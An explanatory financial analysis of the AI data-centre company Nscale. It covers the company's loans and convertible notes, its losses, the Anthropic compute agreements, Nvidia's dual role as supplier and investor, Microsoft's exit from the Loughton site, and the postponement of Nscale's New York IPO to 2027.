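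One of Nscale's existing loans may have been partly for Loughton. In February 2026 Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan for chips in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK, led by the investment firms PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx. The chips were mainly for customers with signed contracts. Nscale did not name the British site, but if it was Loughton, Nscale probably needs another customer before it can use that part of the loan.

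Losing a customer does less damage when a site has a credible date for getting power. At Monarch, Anthropic took the first building soon after Microsoft withdrew.

### The money raised so far

Nscale raised or arranged about $12.1 billion between September 2025 and September 2026. This total includes loans the company had not yet fully drawn, but excludes a revolving credit facility, which works like an overdraft.

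| Date | Type of finance | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | Shares, and payments for shares to be issued later | $1.5 billion | The whole business |
| February 2026 | Delayed-draw loan | $1.4 billion | Chips in Europe |
| March 2026 | Shares | $2 billion | The whole business |
| 2026 | Project loan | $790 million | Narvik data centre |
| August 2026 | Delayed-draw loan | up to $1.85 billion | Mainly chips in Texas |
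| August 2026 | Delayed-draw loan | up to $1.2 billion | Mainly chips in Madison, North Carolina |
| September 2026 | Convertible notes | $3.36 billion | The whole business |

Both August loans received investment-grade ratings, meaning that rating agencies think default is fairly unlikely. Nscale makes large losses, so the ratings probably depend on the customers and the security behind each loan. In Texas the customer is Microsoft, one of the world's safest borrowers.

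Even so, the Texas loan looks far too small for the site. Nscale said it would fund chips for about 275 MW of computing. At The Information's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, those servers would cost nearly $14 billion, more than seven times the loan. By the same estimate, the Madison loan would cover about 60% of the servers for its 40 MW. Microsoft may be paying for much of the Texas hardware in advance, a supplier may be leasing it to Nscale, or Nscale may have to arrange more loans for later batches.

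Nscale sought to raise $3.5 billion through the convertible notes before its listing. The Next Web reported in early September that the company wanted up to $1.5 billion from investors led by the hedge fund Third Point and about $2 billion from Nvidia. Nscale (2026) announced on 25 September that it had raised $3.36 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* that the other investors included Apollo, Citadel and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council.

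Investors other than Nvidia appear to account for the whole shortfall. Bloomberg found in Nscale's amended prospectus of 12 November that Nvidia had committed the full $2 billion, although the September version had disclosed only half of that. That left $1.36 billion from other investors, $140 million less than Nscale wanted. Nvidia accounts for about 60% of the round, and half of its money was not due until around 16 November.

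A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares, in this case when Nscale lists. Noteholders will get their shares at least 10% below the IPO price. At exactly 10%, a holder would receive shares worth about $111 for every $100 lent. On $3.36 billion of notes, holders would gain about $370 million at the expense of the other shareholders. The notes remain debt until Nscale lists, so postponing the IPO keeps that debt on the company's books for longer.

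### Nscale's accounts

Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. The direct cost of providing its services was $189.6 million, according to Rijo, so it spent $1.35 for every dollar it earned, before counting the declining value of its chips. Part of that cost probably came from starting up new equipment in Portugal and Norway during the half-year.

The amended prospectus estimates Nscale's results for the first nine months of the year, including how much of the loss came from operations. KPMG, Nscale's auditor, had not reviewed the estimates. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026), except the non-operating costs, which are the difference between the two losses.

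| First nine months | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $21.3 million | $307.5 million |
| Operating loss | $67.6 million | $837.5 million |
| Financing and other non-operating costs | $365.7 million | $854.4 million |
| Net loss | $433.3 million | $1,691.9 million |

About half of the 2026 loss therefore came from operations. If the same split held in the first six months, operations accounted for roughly $500 million of the $1.02 billion loss, and financing and other costs for slightly more.

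Interest can explain very little of the first-half loss. Nscale had only $137.4 million of debt at the end of June, which would have cost about $10 million over six months even at 15% a year. Most of the non-operating loss probably came from revaluing warrants and similar rights to Nscale's shares, which became much more valuable as the company's valuation rose nearly fivefold in the six months to March 2026. Accounting rules often require a company to record such an increase as a loss, even though it pays out no cash. The operating loss also includes non-cash costs such as depreciation, so the net loss probably overstates how much cash Nscale used up.

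Interest will be a much larger expense for Nscale from now on. Its debt rose from $137.4 million to $5.5 billion between June and September (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). At 8%, interest would cost about $440 million a year, or two-thirds of Nscale's annualised third-quarter revenue. The actual bill may be lower, because the debt probably includes $2.36 billion of convertible notes, which often carry a lower rate. Nscale had also not spent all it had borrowed, and its $3.6 billion in cash reduced its net debt to about $1.9 billion.

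The amended prospectus says, "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth." Nscale had previously said its resources would last at least 12 months, but in November it said it would need more finance in 2027, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026). Construction must be the main reason, because operating losses averaged $93 million a month in the first nine months of 2026, and at that rate the September cash would last more than three years.

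Nscale is already saving money. Eastmoney reports that Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the IPO. The slowdown may conflict with a construction programme that needs more experienced staff.

Its earlier forecasts also look far too high. In March 2026 Nscale expected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, according to fundraising documents by Goldman Sachs that The Information described. To reach the 2026 figure, Nscale would have to earn about $1.2 billion in the fourth quarter, seven times as much as in the third. The 2027 forecast is well above the $18.1 billion a year that Nscale later said all its signed contracts could produce once running.

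On 12 November Nscale raised the total value of its contracts from $103.4 billion to $105.8 billion, Dina reported. The total rose although Microsoft had left Loughton. If Nscale removed about $2.8 billion for that site, it must have added more than $5 billion of other business. The value of contracts in service had grown from $2.6 billion to $6.4 billion in ten weeks. This is about $1.6 billion a month, six times the average for the first eight months of the year but less than half the pace Nscale needs to have all its contracts in service by the end of 2028.

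### The Anthropic agreements

Anthropic's agreements are worth up to $44.6 billion over six years, or about $7.4 billion a year. Microsoft's letter of intent for Monarch covered about 430,000 Vera Rubin chips and 1.35 GW of capacity, according to Data Centre Review. At that ratio, Anthropic's 460 MW would power about 147,000 chips, each costing it about $50,000 a year, or nearly $6 an hour.

In its original Form S-1, filed with the SEC and dated 18 September, Nscale disclosed that it had no committed finance for the agreements, Rijo reported. In the amended version of 12 November, it said it still had to raise at least $30 billion for the Anthropic campus.

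According to Eastmoney, Nscale also disclosed that Anthropic can leave if Nscale fails to obtain the finance or to bring the project into operation on time. An earlier EconoTimes article said a missed deadline would let Anthropic end only part of the agreement. Both descriptions may be correct, since there are several agreements. Anthropic might be able to drop a batch of chips that arrives late, while a failure to finance the building would let it leave all the agreements.

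Anthropic describes its side of the Nscale agreement in the prospectus for its planned IPO. Resvoll (2026), in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*, calls the company's commitments extensive. The prospectus is useful confirmation because Anthropic has no interest in exaggerating what it owes.

The $30 billion is a realistic cost for Anthropic's building alone. Servers for 460 MW would cost about $23 billion at The Information's rate. The building and its electrical equipment might cost nearly $6 billion, based on the average project cost implied by Ofgem's proposed connection fee. The building's 288 gas engines would add $1 billion or more. The other two buildings at Monarch would cost similar amounts.

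The contract should be profitable if Nscale delivers on time. Suppose lenders provide 80% of the $30 billion at 8% interest and Nscale repays them in equal annual amounts over the six years:

| Per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rent from Anthropic | $7.4 billion |
| Running costs, including gas | $0.5 billion |
| Interest and loan repayments | $5.2 billion |
| Left for Nscale | $1.7 billion |

Over six years Nscale would receive just over $10 billion on an investment of $6 billion, and would still own the power station, the building and some ageing chips. That is a good return, but an overrun of 15%, or $4.5 billion, would wipe out the profit from the contract itself if Nscale had to pay it from its own funds. The return also depends on the interest rate and on Anthropic taking the maximum amount.

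Nscale would struggle to find $6 billion of its own. Its September cash plus the final $1 billion from Nvidia comes to about $4.6 billion, and its other projects need some of that. In July Nscale agreed to buy the software company Anyscale for $1.65 billion, though it may be paying partly in shares. The IPO was to raise up to $3 billion, which would nominally have covered the shortfall. Eastmoney notes that a listing would also make it easier for Nscale to borrow.

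The $24 billion loan would be even harder to arrange. It would be about 13 times as large as Nscale's Texas loan and would depend on Anthropic, a much younger company than Microsoft with very large commitments to other suppliers. Lenders would probably ask for a higher interest rate, a guarantee from a stronger company, or a large payment in advance. A 20% prepayment like the one Microsoft agreed with IREN would bring in almost $9 billion and solve much of the problem, but there is no sign that Anthropic has offered one.

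Anthropic's right to leave makes the loan harder to arrange. Lenders want a customer who cannot leave, but Anthropic is fully committed only once Nscale has the money. Companies usually solve this by signing the loan and confirming the customer contract on the same day. Lenders may also ask for time to rescue a late project before Anthropic cancels. Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping some way out, because it needs the chips from late 2027 and must know early enough to order elsewhere if Nscale cannot pay for them.

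Anthropic also has other suppliers. In August 2026 it signed a $10 billion agreement with the start-up Volta, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 45 billion AI compute deal with Nscale* (2026). But Anthropic could not quickly replace 460 MW while computing power is scarce, so it has a reason to tolerate a short delay.

### What a six-month delay would cost

A six-month delay to Anthropic's whole building would defer about $3.7 billion of Nscale's revenue. The term for each batch of chips starts when Anthropic accepts that batch, so the payments would begin and end six months later unless Anthropic used its right to leave.

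Interest would still be due on any money Nscale had already borrowed. At 8% a year, the extra cost depends on how far the project had got:

| Already borrowed | Stage of the project | Interest over six months |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Building and power station under way, few chips bought | $200 million |
| $15 billion | About half the servers bought | $600 million |
| $24 billion | Everything bought, nothing in service | $960 million |

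A delay therefore costs least if Nscale learns of it before buying the chips. A problem with an air permit in spring 2027 would do much less financial damage than a faulty cooling system at the end of that year. Delayed-draw loans help because Nscale can wait to draw the money until it needs it.

Loan budgets normally cover interest only for the planned construction period plus a small margin. If Nscale also had to start repaying on a fixed date, the bill would be much larger. On the loan in the example, six months of interest and repayments would come to about $2.6 billion, with no rent from Anthropic to cover it. Nscale had only $1 billion more than that in total cash at the end of September.

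A complete six-month stoppage is a severe case. Nscale plans to open the building one wing at a time, and each of the four wings would earn about $1.9 billion a year. If two were ready on time and two were six months late, the delay would defer about $1.9 billion. But if Nscale missed the contract deadline and Anthropic left, Nscale could lose the full $44.6 billion. It and its lenders would then have to find another customer for chips that lose value every month.

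### Nvidia as supplier and investor

Nvidia supplies nearly all of Nscale's chips and owns part of the company. In the September 2025 funding round it received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), which took its stake above 5%, according to *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026). Its Nscale shares carry no votes. Nvidia also holds $2 billion of convertible notes, which make it one of Nscale's largest creditors until the listing.

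Nvidia has also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, as w.media reported. Some of Nvidia's money could therefore pass from Anthropic to Nscale as rent, and from Nscale back to Nvidia as payment for chips, which critics call circular finance.

Critics worry that deals in which Nvidia helps fund its own customers make demand for AI look stronger than it is. Nvidia records a sale when Nscale buys its chips, even if Nvidia supplied some of the money. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia holds about $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips, so a fall in demand would reduce both its sales and the value of its investments. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment such as Lucent lent money to start-ups that bought their products, then lost heavily when many of those customers failed.

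Nvidia's investment is also a weaker endorsement of Nscale than the same sum from an ordinary investor would be. Nvidia keeps well over half of its chip revenue as gross profit. If Nscale bought $23 billion of servers for Anthropic, Nvidia could lose its entire $2 billion investment and still make money overall.

The usual reply is that Nvidia provides only a small part of the money. Its $2 billion is less than 9% of the cost of those servers, and most of the rest has to come from lenders who don't profit from chip sales and will examine the project themselves. Even if Anthropic passed all of Nvidia's $10 billion to Nscale, which is very unlikely, the money would cover less than a quarter of the contract. Anthropic also has paying customers whose demand for its models does not depend on Nvidia's investments. It plans to use up to 2 GW of chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, which shows that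 it has a choice of supplier. But AMD has promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so the plan does not show that Anthropic's deals are free of circular finance.

This reply is convincing for Nscale's largest contracts. Microsoft would pay for its share from its huge existing business, and Nvidia's money is too small to account for Anthropic's order. The worry is more justified for the $3.36 billion of notes, where Nvidia put in more than all the other investors combined.

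Nscale's dependence on Nvidia is a more immediate danger than circular finance. Nscale warned in its amended prospectus that Nvidia has no obligation to give it priority for chips, favourable prices or early access to new products. If chips were scarce, Nscale could have to wait behind larger buyers even if it had a finished building, a willing customer and a loan.

Nvidia may also become less willing to invest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, the day Nscale filed the amendment. Venture investors and company founders expect Nvidia to make fewer deals, and The Information thinks that the deals at Nscale and Firmus, another Nvidia-backed company, depend on Nvidia continuing to invest at the same pace, according to Dina. Nvidia had already signed an agreement to buy the final $1 billion of Nscale's notes, so new management would have found it hard to withdraw that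 money. It had made no such commitment for Anthropic's building, where Nscale's share of the cost could be three times what Nvidia put into the notes.

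## The postponed stock-market listing

Nscale planned to sell shares in New York in the autumn of 2026, but by early December it had reportedly postponed the sale until 2027. The weak market for neocloud shares was probably the main reason. Microsoft's exit from Loughton made the sale harder, but the market had already weakened when the news broke.

### From the first draft to the public filing

Nscale submitted its first draft registration to the SEC on 17 February 2026, according to Rijo. US rules let a company submit a draft confidentially, so that it can answer the regulator's questions before competitors and customers see its accounts. Three weeks later, Nscale (2026) announced the $2 billion funding round that valued it at $14.6 billion. Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries led the round.

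In May Nscale put a new English parent company on top of the group and split each share into 60. A split lowers the price of each share without changing what the company is worth, and companies often do it before a listing.

Bloomberg reported on 21 August that Nscale wanted to raise $3 billion in a stock-market listing as soon as September, according to *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). But Nscale did not publish its Form S-1 until 18 September. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22 banks on the share sale.

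A company must publish its registration at least 15 days before it starts a roadshow, the meetings where it and its banks present the shares to large investors. Nscale could have started its roadshow from 3 October. It had not started by 19 October and was still answering the SEC's comments, according to 钛媒体's *消息称AI云厂商Nscale IPO估值目标遭投资者反对*. A roadshow usually takes one to two weeks, so a listing in October was already unlikely when the Telegraph reported Microsoft's exit.

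### The valuation

Nscale wanted investors to value it at $30 billion to $35 billion, more than twice its valuation in March. Some investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion instead, 10% to 30% above the March figure.

Nscale's case rests on its contracts, which had grown much faster than its asking price. In March its valuation was about 38% of the value of its contracts at the end of 2025. A $30 billion valuation would have been 29% of the $103.4 billion in contracts reported in the September prospectus.

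The investors' range is 15% to 18% of the value of the contracts, so they were paying less than half as much per dollar of promised business as the March investors had. The lower price is defensible because most of the growth in contracts came from Anthropic's order, for which Nscale had neither the money nor the building. Doubts about the price also predated the news about Microsoft. In late September the Financial Times's Alphaville column said a $35 billion valuation looked heroic for such an untested company, according to The Week's *Nscale's $35bn IPO* (2026). The Information published its criticism of the unbuilt data centres at about the same time.

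Listing at a low valuation would leave Nscale's existing shareholders with a smaller share of the company. If Nscale raised $3 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, the buyers would own 10%. The holders of its $3.36 billion of convertible notes, who get their shares at a discount of at least 10%, would own about 12%. At a valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion, the two groups together would own 35% to 42% instead of 22%. Existing shareholders therefore have a strong reason to wait if they expect the market to recover.

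### The market for neoclouds

Banks usually price a new company's shares by comparing it with similar listed companies. For Nscale, the closest comparison is CoreWeave. Dina reported that CoreWeave's shares fell 25% in the week before the Loughton news, their worst week in almost a year. The same fall from $30 billion would give $22.5 billion, more than halfway to the range that investors suggested.

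In the same period Firmus, an Australian neocloud that Nvidia also backs, abandoned its IPO because too few investors wanted the shares. 钛媒体 reported that the investors who proposed the lower valuation for Nscale had Firmus's failure in mind. That failure also showed Nscale's banks the risk of offering shares at too high a price. A failed IPO is worse than a late one because lenders and customers see that investors have turned the company down.

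Share prices remained erratic in November. CoreWeave rose almost 25% on 11 November after good results, then fell about 7% the next day, when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. Nebius fell about 17% that day after a weak forecast, according to 金融界's *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026). Eastmoney reported that both companies' shares were still far below their earlier highs in early December. Such large swings in comparable shares make it very hard to agree a price for a new one.

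### How the listing slipped

The reported date moved back several times, while the valuation Nscale wanted hardly changed.

| Date of report | Expected listing | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | As soon as September | Not given |
| 27 September | Not given | $35 billion |
| 18 and 19 October | As soon as October | About $30 billion sought, $16 billion to $19 billion suggested by investors |
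| 29 October | On schedule | $30 billion |
| 10 November | Possibly delayed until 2027 | $35 billion |
| 3 December | First quarter of 2027, most likely March | More than $30 billion sought |

The 29 October entry comes from a memo to staff by Josh Payne, the chief executive. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about the postponement, so the memo is the closest thing to a statement from him on the timetable. US law restricts how a company may promote its shares while it is registering them, so his lawyers may have advised him not to comment.

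The Telegraph reported on 10 November, in a story relayed by KSEV Radio, that executives were still only considering a delay. The report of 3 December, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, gave a more specific date but described it as open to change. Nscale might list earlier than March. There is no sign that it has withdrawn its registration.

The SEC's rules on the age of accounts may partly explain the choice of March. A company filing on Form S-1 normally cannot sell shares on accounts that are 135 or more days old, and Nscale's June accounts reached that age on 12 November. EconoTimes reported that Nscale filed an amended prospectus that day with only rough estimates for the third quarter, because it had not finished closing its books. Nscale could not have listed until it added full third-quarter accounts.

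Nscale could use those accounts only until mid-February. After that, a company selling shares for the first time generally needs audited accounts for the whole of 2026, which Nscale's auditor might finish in late February or March. If Nscale did not list by mid-February, the earliest practical date would be about March.

### What Nscale had to disclose about Loughton

Nscale had no fixed deadline for telling investors that Microsoft had left Loughton. A prospectus remains a draft until the SEC declares the registration effective, usually just before trading begins. Until then, the company can correct it but cannot complete a sale. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the version that took effect contained a false statement about something important or was misleading because it left out a fact. Nscale therefore had to describe Loughton correctly before it sold shares, and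 it had not sold any by early December.

Companies that are already listed have less time, as they must report the end of a material agreement within four business days. This rule excludes most contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless the company depends heavily on them, so it might not have covered Loughton.

Microsoft's exit could affect parts of a prospectus beyond the contract total. Any description of Loughton as having a customer, or power due by a certain date, would be wrong. A warning that customers *might* leave delayed sites could mislead investors after one had already left.

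SEC staff tell companies not to rely on percentages alone when judging whether a change is material, so the withdrawal could still be material even though Loughton is a small share of the contracts. Investors would be relying on Nscale's dates for a dozen unfinished sites, so the prospectus should say, in a sentence or two, that a main customer has left one of them over a missed date.

Nscale amended its prospectus on 12 November, 25 days after the Telegraph's story. 金融界 notes that this was the first update since September. Nscale raised its contract total and wrote that it expected Microsoft to remain an important customer. Both statements can be true, but a reader could not learn from either that Microsoft had left Loughton. It is unclear whether Nscale mentioned the site elsewhere in the document or whether the SEC had asked about it. The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company,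 and the replies, no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so outsiders may not learn whether it asked until after the listing.

Nscale announced the convertible notes about three weeks before the public learned that Microsoft had withdrawn. US law prohibits misleading buyers in private sales too, so if Nscale already knew that Microsoft was leaving, and the loss was material, it should have told the noteholders. There is no evidence that it failed to do so. It is not known when Microsoft terminated the agreement, and large investors such as Third Point could question the company directly.

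### How much Loughton mattered

The argument for blaming Loughton for the postponement rests partly on timing. Nscale was preparing to sell shares within weeks when one of its two main customers left a site that Nscale had promoted for almost two years. Wheatley called the exit a massive setback for the IPO. The first report of a postponement appeared three weeks later. A report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, carried by 东方财富网 as *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), gives obstacles at the British and Norwegian sites as a reason for the delay, alongside weaker investor confidence.

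Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton also looked like part of a pattern. It had reportedly dropped its plans for the West Virginia campus in the summer. In early November it was reported to have turned down an option to rent more capacity in Texas (Lee, 2026, *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty*). 金融界 describes this as a decision not to renew the Texas contract, but that is unlikely because the contract has years to run. It is unclear which option Lee means, since Nscale had withdrawn an earlier statement that Microsoft held an option on 700 MW there. Still, an investor reading these reports could reasonably wonder how much more Microsoft would buy from Nscale. Nscale's largest customer, presumably Microsoft, provided 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

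Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft's business in Britain and Ireland, said in an October interview that the decision had to do with Nscale's difficulty in securing a reliable power supply, 金融界 reported. This confirms what the order of events had suggested, and is less worrying for Nscale than a fall in Microsoft's demand would be. The exit is weak evidence of such a fall, though it is a fair reason to doubt Nscale's promises about power.

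The chief executive of Aker, one of Nscale's largest shareholders, dismissed Loughton as a "minor contract", according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). Aker has an interest in reassuring buyers, but the figures support the description. The gap between the $30 billion that Nscale wanted and what investors suggested was $11 billion to $14 billion. If Loughton had brought in $2.8 billion of rent and Nscale had kept a generous 20% as profit, the site would have earned about $560 million over its whole life, or 4% to 5% of the gap. Nscale also signed enough new business after Microsoft left to raise its contract total. In late September, Anthropic had used a contractual right to buy more capacity in West Virginia.

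The order of events also supports this. Nscale had already missed its September target, and CoreWeave's fall, Firmus's failure and the published doubts about the valuation all came before the Telegraph's story. The report that investors wanted a much lower price appeared within a day of that story and described their proposal as recent, so they had probably formed their view without knowing that Microsoft had withdrawn. They could have known about the grid delay, which was already public, and some may have valued Nscale lower because of it, but the report gives Firmus as the reason.

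CoreWeave, also a Microsoft supplier, went ahead with its own listing about three weeks after a March 2025 report that Microsoft had withdrawn from some of their agreements. In a nervous market, it sold shares at $40 each, below the $47 to $55 it had sought, and raised $1.5 billion, much less than planned. CoreWeave had far more capacity running than Nscale has, which made it easier for investors to overlook the bad news.

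Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton was most likely a secondary cause of the postponement. Nscale would probably have postponed even if Microsoft had stayed, because investors wanted to pay little more than half its price. If neocloud shares had been rising, Nscale could probably have added a paragraph about the withdrawal to its prospectus and gone ahead. The withdrawal probably contributed by making Nscale's dates for Narvik, Texas and West Virginia harder to believe.

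The market explanation is more convincing because Nscale still had so much money to raise that it had good reason to list quickly if it could get an acceptable price. To list in March, it will have to finish its accounts, satisfy the SEC and hold a roadshow. By then, investors will be able to check whether the first buildings at Narvik opened on time.
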